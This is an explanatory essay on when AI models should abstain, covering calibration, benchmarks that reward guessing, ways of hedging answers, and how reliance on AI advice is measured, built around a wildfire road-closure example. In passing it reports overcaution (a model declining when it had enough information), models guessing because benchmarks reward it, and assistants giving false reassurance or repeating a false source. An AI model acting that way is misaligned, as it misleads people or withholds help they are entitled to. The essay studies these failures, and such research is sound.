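In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A road closure from an hour ago doesn't appear in the training text at all. But a model can avoid wrong answers by saying "I don't know".

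In the second stage, developers make the model more useful and measure their progress with tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that only one gave any credit for "I don't know".

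Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With that penalty, Chow's rule gives a threshold of *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 0.9 threshold matches the road question when the resident can ring the county. They want these penalties in the mainstream tests that companies compete on, since one extra test for false answers can't outweigh many that reward guessing.

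Their argument explains why a model might guess even if it could recognise its own uncertainty. It doesn't show that models recognise uncertainty well, and stating the confidence threshold is not enough to make them follow it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested Qwen3-14B with required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. At most 35% and 15% of its answers, respectively, should have been wrong, but 43% were wrong across the two thresholds. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for a wrong answer. Penalties might still work better in training than in a prompt.

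### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers test how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by ranking its answers from most to least confident. They then lower the threshold one answer at a time and record coverage and selective risk at each step. The table shows these steps for the ten residents' questions from the wildfire example.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage if the assistant stops here | Selective risk |
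|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 91% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 85% | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 78% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 62% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 55% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 40% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. A lower curve is better, and its average height, about 13% here, summarises it in one number. The average would be 6% if all three wrong answers came last, and about 30% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

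The curve depends only on how the assistant ranks its answers by confidence. If the assistant halved every confidence score, the curve would stay the same, but a threshold of 75% would now block every answer. A system therefore needs to rank its answers well to have a good curve, and it also needs accurate probabilities if a chosen threshold is to give the intended point on that curve.

### Filters, selectors and trained models

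A confidence filter leaves the model unchanged and checks each answer before the user sees it. One version asks the model whether its answer is true and measures how strongly it favours the word "True" over "False". Researchers then calibrate the scores on questions with known answers. A trained selector is a separate component that learns from the model's past right and wrong answers. Abstention training changes the model itself by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and scoring declining between the two.

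*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares these methods using Qwen3-14B without web search. The researchers calibrated the filter on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to other TriviaQA questions. They tested every method on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, without further adjustment. Points follow the paper's scoring scheme, which gives zero for declining.

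| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | Points per 100 questions | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
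| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always declining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors, but on NQ-Open, every method did worse than never answering. When the required confidence was 85%, meaning at most 15% of answers should be wrong, about 11% of the selector's answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 34% on NQ-Open.

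The selector's ranking remained more reliable than its probabilities. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it scored the right one higher 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 79% on NQ-Open. But its scores no longer matched the actual chance that an answer was right. Part of the failure came from strict automatic marking, which rejected some right answers. After a partial human review corrected some of the marks, the selector's loss on NQ-Open fell to 0.4 points per hundred questions, which could be due to chance, but the selector still showed no clear benefit over always declining.

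Abstention training gave different results in repeated runs. One difficulty is that the training compares several replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their scores equally, so the model learns nothing from the comparison about when to decline.

### What abstention training adds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that abstention training did better, but mostly because it improved the models' answers. They compared methods at equal coverage (the share of questions answered), since a system can reduce its errors just by answering less. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so these figures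 don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline.

At a given coverage *c*, they split selective risk into parts:

selective risk = r₀ / c − A − D × (1 − c) / c

Here r₀ is the error rate when the model answers everything. *A* is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *D* is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. With the 75% threshold in the ten-answer example, r₀ is 0.3, *c* is 0.6 and *A* is zero. Two of the four declined answers were wrong, so *D* is 0.5 and selective risk is 0.5 − 0.33, or 17%.

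Zhang and colleagues tested a training method called TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84% of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original models would have got wrong. A filter that sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning did about as well, at 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

They therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a filter afterwards. Their best filter overall was a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity as input. The table gives average selective risk, with coverage matched within each row.

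| Abstention method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with filter | Model trained for accuracy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filter's small advantage over TruthRL came from one of the three models, and TruthRL was slightly better on the other two. The filter's greater advantage is that designers can adjust it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for declining, its coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. That would make TruthRL hard to use in an assistant that needs one threshold for questions about burns and another for questions about roads.

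Training a model to judge its own ability can also damage that ability. Yang and colleagues trained models to recognise which problems to hand over. Models that learned by copying the correct labels kept only about a third of their mathematical performance on average, while those that learned through trial and reward kept nearly all of it.

Prompts avoid this damage, but their results at equal coverage are mixed. Zong and colleagues compared their full prompt with a filter based on the model's stated confidence. The prompt reduced selective risk from 57% to 52% for a small Llama model and made little difference for a Gemini model. For GPT-5 mini, selective risk was higher with the prompt (36%) than with the filter (32%). Şenol's self-questioning prompt was hard to adjust. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% reduced average coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, presumably because the models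 gave nearly all their information high scores.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, tests models on 6,000 questions about subjects such as law, health and software, which they answer without searching. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining scores zero. Overall scores run from −100 to 100. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

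Claude Fable 5.2 now ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so models have probably improved more than the scores suggest.

A one-point penalty sets the threshold at only 50%. At the nine-point penalty for the road question, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than declining everything. Fable might decline more often if the test's prompt stated the larger penalty. But the prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, states only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, not how much better.

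The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model that declined everything would score a perfect 0%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The rate is easy to misread as selective risk, which is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. For Fable, the rounded figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, although only about 13% of its answers are wrong.

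AbstentionBench, introduced in 2025, also includes questions with missing information or false premises. Zong and colleagues cite the paper. According to its title, reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Such questions are common early in an emergency. For example, if nobody has checked whether Canyon Road is open, even a model with perfect recall and a good search engine can't find out.

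### Confidence when the facts have changed

During a fire, an assistant can be most confident in answers that have just become wrong. Suppose answers 1 and 3 in the ten-answer table relied on county pages about roads that have since closed. The assistant's confidence stays the same because it has seen no new information. Two of its four answers above 90% confidence are now wrong, as are three of the six above 75% and five of all ten. Selective risk is 50% at all three thresholds, so raising the threshold withholds more answers without making the remaining ones more likely to be right.

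Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied outdated answers using 3,511 questions, labelled by whether the answer had changed after each model's training ended. They found that confidence checks miss outdated answers because a model can be confident in something that used to be true. Checking whether repeated answers agree has the same weakness, since a model may give the same outdated answer every time.

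Models also often give outdated answers about facts that changed before their training ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Models that had completed only the first stage of training gave the current answer to 4% of prompts and a real but older answer to 81%. They never declined to answer, but developers usually teach models to decline in later training, so this result is weak evidence about finished chatbots.

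Elbadry and colleagues did find that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could predict which facts had changed, including facts it had not seen in training. The signal it detected was separate from the models' uncertainty, so an assistant could use it to decide when to search, even when its uncertainty was low. But knowing that a road's status may have changed isn't enough to determine whether the road is open.

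### Why searching doesn't settle it

Search can supply newer facts, but it can also make a model too willing to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on unanswerable questions. The models correctly declined 16% to 20% of the time when the search results contained only evidence that seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when the results contained only evidence against answering. The questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. In the first hour of a fire, people post that a road is open or closed, and hardly anyone posts that its status is unknown, so a search may return mostly evidence that seems to support an answer.

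Several posts that agree may also come from one mistaken person. Suppose the road is equally likely to be open or closed, and each post is right 80% of the time. If three independent posts say it is open, the chance they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 80%. An assistant that treats copies as independent would wrongly pass a 90% threshold.

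Models often miss disagreement between sources, though it should be an easier warning to notice. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between sources and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest. Claude also tended to decline even when it had enough information to answer.

The decision to decline can also depend on the earlier conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how models respond to a claim alongside evidence they had retrieved. When the evidence was neutral and the assistant had already stated the claim confidently, Gemma declined 32 percentage points less often than without that earlier statement. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss declined 41 points more often. That user had asked for confirmation, so some of these replies may only have said that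 the model couldn't confirm the claim. Still, an assistant that has told a resident that Canyon Road is open may be less likely to admit later that it doesn't know.

### Calibrating for an emergency

Researchers need known answers to calibrate a model's confidence, and in an emergency those answers arrive late. Calibration partly carried over between subjects in *CALIBER* (2026), where models trained to estimate their confidence on mathematics problems also gave better, though still imperfect, estimates on science and trivia questions. But those questions also have fixed answers, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

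Live-news audits fill only part of this gap, since Suzgun and colleagues gave chatbots no option to decline in their main test. A better test would replay past emergencies. Researchers could collect the web pages available at each hour, ask assistants questions using only those pages, and mark the answers against what investigators later established. They could then draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each hour to see whether a threshold chosen on ordinary days still worked.

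Such a test would need to cover many emergencies. Five hundred questions about one fire may all depend on the same outdated county page, so they provide much less evidence than five hundred questions spread across fifty fires. Until researchers have that evidence, an age limit on sources is a sensible addition to a confidence threshold. An assistant could decline to call a road open unless it had an official report from, say, the last fifteen minutes, however confident it was.

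## What can an assistant say when it is only partly sure?

An assistant that can't safely call Canyon Road open can still tell the resident what the county last reported and when, mention what people have posted since, and suggest what to do in the meantime.

### Rewriting a confident reply

Suppose the assistant was going to answer her three o'clock question with "Yes, Canyon Road is open. It's the quickest way out, at about fifteen minutes." That answer relies on the county's page from two o'clock. Suppose its search has also found two newer items. At 2:40 somebody posted that there were flames beside Canyon Road, and at 2:50 the fire department named the north road as the evacuation route. A better reply would be:

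> "Leave now by the north road. The fire department named it as the evacuation route at 2:50 p.m. I can't confirm that Canyon Road is still open. The county showed it open at 2 p.m., but at 2:40 someone posted that there were flames beside it, and I've found no official word on that. The county road line has the latest closures, but don't wait if you can't get through."

| Part of the reply | Wording here | What it does for the resident |
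|---|---|---|
| Advice that is safe whichever report is true | "Leave now by the north road" | She can act before anyone settles the question |
| Confirmed facts kept apart from unconfirmed ones | "no official word on that" | She won't mistake a rumour for a closure |
| Time stamps | 2 p.m., 2:40, 2:50 | She can see that the county's report is the oldest |
| Named sources | The county, the fire department, "someone" | She can judge how far to believe each one |
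| An official channel | The county road line | She can get newer information than the assistant has |
| A probability | Left out | – |

The safe advice, to take the north road, sends her on a needless detour if Canyon Road is open. With the same illustrative scores as before (1 for good advice, −9 for sending her towards a closed road and −2 for a needless detour), the north road is the better advice whenever Canyon Road is less than about 77% likely to be open. If the chance that it was open was 80% before the 2:40 post, and such a post is twice as likely when the road is closed as when it is open, the chance falls to 67%. One unconfirmed post can therefore change the advice, even though it is far too weak as evidence for the assistant to announce a closure.

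The reply leaves out a probability because the assistant has no good way to estimate one. Students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study made better decisions about salting roads when they saw the chance of freezing, but those forecasts were accurate. People also disagree about what a chatbot's percentage means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that an answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely it followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. "There's about a two in three chance that the road is open" is harder to misread than "67% confident".

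Naming a source helps only if the source supports the claim. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which the linked pages failed to support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. In its review of earlier experiments, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when the support is weak.

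Referring people to the official channel matters most when the assistant has little else to offer. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an assistant for policy research, some users welcomed "I don't know" as a sign of honesty, but one warned that after enough such replies, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another pointed out that a helpful person who didn't know the answer would suggest somebody who might.

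### Ranges and verbal warnings in the news

Organisations often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this. In its first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text giving an estimate of UK unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some also saw a range around the estimate. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

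| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In pooled data from four online experiments with 4,249 participants, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source barely changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with a verbal warning (0.21).

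They then ran a test with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimated unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

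If readers had taken an uncertain number as exact, they trusted it too much, so a drop in trust isn't necessarily a loss. The verbal warning also told them less than the range did. A range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people shows that the estimate is probably within about 5% of the truth, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't indicate how far off it might be.

But readers don't seem to use the size of a range much. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. The word "estimated" on its own had no effect, apparently because readers didn't notice it as a warning.

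Averages also hide some disagreement about ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

A road is either open or closed, so an assistant can't give a range for it. The closest equivalent is probably to state exactly what information it has and what it lacks, such as "open at 2 p.m., nothing official since". That should work better than "the situation may change", but these experiments tested only statistics.

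### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge expressing either the system's own doubt ("I'm not sure, but…") or general doubt ("It's unclear, but…"). Participants could look anything up.

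| Share of participants' final answers that were right | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's unclear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Questions the AI got right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |

"I'm not sure" reduced over-reliance without making people reject more correct answers. The smaller overall gain from "It's unclear" could be due to chance. Neither wording changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, but "I'm not sure" made them less willing to use it. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

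The researchers hedged answers at random, so a hedge gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people warier of all of the system's answers, half of which were wrong. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the "I'm not sure" group avoided the mistake 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

The same random hedges could do harm if the assistant were more accurate. Within the "It's unclear" group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 15 when it was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, hedging at random pays only for an assistant that is right less than about 57% of the time. (This is a rough estimate from an exploratory analysis.)

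Participants clicked on a source for about a third of the questions but said they used the linked sources for about two-thirds, so some may have read only the titles. That is a good reason to put the time and the source in the reply itself instead of behind a link.

Small changes of wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer, and a strong hedge can have almost the same effect as not answering. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's".

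### What the model's wording leaves out

A chatbot's usual explanations leave out much of the information the model has about its own reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. In the first set of experiments, participants saw the model's usual explanations. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The same was true of participants' confidence only about 60% of the time, and guessing would have achieved 50%.

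Other participants saw explanations of different lengths that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the opening phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

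However, participants who also had to answer the questions themselves did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model would have been right 39% of the time. The resident is better placed because she has a second road and a phone number. A warning is more useful when the assistant also gives her something to do about it.

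### Newer experiments

Kim's gain in accuracy has not clearly held up in studies from 2026. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions but showed the AI's uncertainty as scores and colours instead of words. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more. Scoring each step of the AI's reasoning made them check other sources less, perhaps because they felt the scores had already done the checking. No display reliably improved accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Hedging often makes people more cautious, but it doesn't reliably help them choose which answers to doubt.

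The largest recent test is the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, with 5,151 US adults who use AI. Each person saw one chatbot reply about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Participants rated replies marked high-confidence as slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5). They then learned whether the reply was right. Among those who had seen a confidence marking, trust rose by 0.45 points if the reply was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, so errors again lowered trust more than correct replies raised it.

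The researchers suggest that confident errors are especially damaging. Averaged over right and wrong replies, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence reply and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. The difference is small, and may be partly because trust in confident replies started higher. Hedging may slightly reduce the trust lost after an error, but whether the answer was right mattered far more.

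### Caveats that don't help

A caveat is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it adds "please verify this" to all of them, an answer with the caveat is still 80% likely to be right, so the user has learned nothing. Suppose instead that it adds the caveat to 30 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. An answer with the caveat is then 50% likely to be right and one without it is 93% likely, so the user knows which answers to check.

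A caveat can also come too late. In its test of foreign propaganda, NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* and summarised it. The magazine had never published the story. Pro-Russian sites had spread it through a video imitating the magazine's branding. The reply did not mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation. Morgan Wack told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing, but he doubted that it excuses a reply that has already repeated the falsehood several times.

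Even a reader who reached the sixth paragraph would have believed that a real magazine had reported the story. The caveat covered the lack of confirmation but not the worse error, the false source. Long replies make this more likely, because readers have to work out for themselves which uncertain parts matter, as *U-Lens* (2026) points out.

An assistant can also admit that it lacks information and still falsely reassure people. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested an emergency-preparedness assistant built on Claude with 69 cases based on real US weather alerts. Without access to the alerts, the assistant gave falsely reassuring replies in 26 cases. When Fadurudeen also told it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts, it gave such replies in 31 cases, an increase that could be due to chance. These replies implied that conditions were calm, though the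 assistant never denied that an alert existed.

When given the alerts, the assistant never gave false reassurance, but under a neutral prompt it raised some alarm in about seven-eighths of the cases with no alert. The prompt designed for the finished product reduced this to zero. Only one person labelled the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but false reassurance was far rarer when the assistant had the alerts than when it admitted to not having them. In the wildfire, "I can't see live closures, but Canyon Road should be fine" would be a dangerous reply even though its first half is honest.

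### Advice from officials and AI companies

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sums up its guidance on crisis communication as "be first, be right, be credible". The first two aims conflict when nobody has confirmed the facts, so the CDC advises officials to speak early and explain what they know, what they don't know and how they are trying to find out.

The rewritten reply does most of this, but an assistant is in a weaker position than an official. Unlike a county officer, it can't send someone to look at Canyon Road, and it often can't promise an update at four o'clock. It also has less reason to be first, because being early with a rumour gains little. For an assistant, speed mostly means passing on official reports without delay.

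As a rule of thumb, OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. By this standard, the assistant should tell the resident how old the county's report is, because the resident might then take a different route. It should probably leave out a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

Anthropic's constitution says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should avoid needless caveats. It also says that when someone's life may be at risk, Claude should always give basic safety information or refer them to emergency services, even if it can't say anything else. Answering only "I don't know" about the road would therefore not be enough.

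The constitution also allows Claude's judgement of the evidence to differ from that of official bodies, which could help or harm people in a fire. An assistant should warn users that the county's report that a road is open is an hour old, but it would be reckless to overrule an official closure because a few people had posted that the road looked clear. An assistant should need far stronger evidence to contradict a warning than to question a reassurance, just as it should need more evidence to call a road open than to call it closed.

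### Official alerts written with AI

Emergency managers have begun using chatbots to write messages to the public. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but experts believe many do anyway. Chatbots appeal partly because officials often write badly under pressure. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give the example of a chemical leak alert that tells people to "initiate SIP protocols", meaning shelter in place. A chatbot could easily turn that into "Go indoors and stay there."

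Asking a chatbot to reword a fact that an official has confirmed is much safer than asking it to supply one. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an AI-generated graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike. According to Bittle, the manager wanted people to focus on the danger to the county, but the graphic was wrong. A graphic like this has no obvious place to state uncertainty, and it carried the authority of the official who published it.

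People seem to find such messages more acceptable if a person has checked them. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes surveys of the public in the US and the UK in which trust rose when a crisis message disclosed the use of AI, especially if it also mentioned human oversight. But a person published the Alabama graphic, and a meteorologist raised the alarm about it. A label promising human review deserves trust only if the reviewer knows enough to catch the mistake.

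## How can over-reliance and under-reliance be measured?

Suppose the assistant advises the resident to leave by the north road, and she does. She may have followed the advice, or she may have already chosen that road because she saw smoke over the canyon. A researcher who knows only what the assistant wrote and where she drove can't tell which, and asking her afterwards how much she trusts the assistant wouldn't answer the question either.

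### Why trust ratings aren't enough

People who say they trust a machine more don't necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast with reliability as dependence did, so a designer who measured only trust would probably overestimate how much an improvement had changed behaviour.

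Asking people how much they relied on an AI system has similar limits. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the system's advice.

Even an accurate count of how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they follow the right advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right about seven of ten decisions and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations. All ten final decisions are right if the person rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the person rejects three correct ones instead.

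### A first answer, advice and a final answer

Researchers usually deal with this by asking people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. This design, called the judge-advisor system, comes from research on how people take advice from each other. Jones and colleagues used it in their chatbot experiments.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that researchers need a person's first answer to tell whether the AI talked that person out of a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. They set aside cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because these don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. When the two differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes. The last column gives an invented set of 45 cases.

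| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two scores from these outcomes:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right = 18/30 = 0.6

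relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong = 9/15 = 0.6

Subtracting each relative measure from 1 gives the under-reliance rate (12/30, or 0.4) and the over-reliance rate (6/15, also 0.4). A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

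Several other measures also count questions where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose there were 55 of these, and the shared answer was right in 50 and wrong in 5. If the person kept every one of those answers, the results over all 100 questions would be:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (50 + 18 + 9) / 100 | 77% | Whether the advice made any difference |
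| Agreement | (55 + 18 + 6) / 100 | 79% | Whether the person would have given the same answer anyway |
| Switch fraction | (18 + 6) / 45 | 53% | Whether switching was a good idea |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (18 + 9) / 45 | 60% | Whether the mistakes came from following advice or ignoring it |
| Relative AI reliance | 18 / 30 | 60% | What the person does when the AI is wrong |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 / 15 | 60% | What the person does when the AI is right |
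| Under-reliance rate | 12 / 30 | 40% | How much harm the rejected advice would have prevented |
| Over-reliance rate | 6 / 15 | 40% | How much harm the bad advice did |

The agreement figure is high partly because 55 of the 79 agreements existed before the person saw any advice. Accuracy after initial disagreement, one of the measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), excludes those cases but can favour people who follow the AI blindly. Someone who switched to the AI's answer every time would score 30/45, or 67%, compared with 60% in the example.

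A similar problem can arise in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised people's overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

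For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If the resident guesses that the drive will take 30 minutes, the assistant estimates 50 and she settles on 40, she has moved 10 of the 20 minutes towards the advice. The weight is therefore 0.5, and it would be the same whether the advice was good or bad. The measure is undefined when her first guess matches the advice, and it doesn't suit a choice between categories such as "open" and "closed".

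### One dataset, three rates of over-reliance

Researchers also use the same names for different calculations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives formulas that divide both kinds of mistake by all initial disagreements. An older approach counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake. The three methods give very different results for the 100 questions.

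| Cases included | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the AI was wrong (for over-reliance) or right (for under-reliance) | 6/15 = 40% | 12/30 = 40% |
| All initial disagreements | 6/45 = 13% | 12/45 = 27% |
| All wrong advice (for over-reliance) or all right advice (for under-reliance) | 11/20 = 55% | 12/80 = 15% |

Depending on the method of calculation, this person appears to make both mistakes equally often, to be mainly too sceptical or to be mainly too trusting. A published rate of over-reliance therefore means little unless the researchers also state what they divided by.

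The terminology can also mislead, because researchers use different names for the same thing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a "technology dominance" approach that classes a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "beneficial over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues would call the same switch correct AI reliance.

Combining the two rates into one number loses information. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, which gives 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in the example. A person who followed right advice 15% of the time and wrong advice 10% of the time would also score 1.5, despite ignoring most of the advice.

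### Judging advice or just rarely switching

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After giving a first answer, participants saw an AI's verdict. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict.

| | AI's verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
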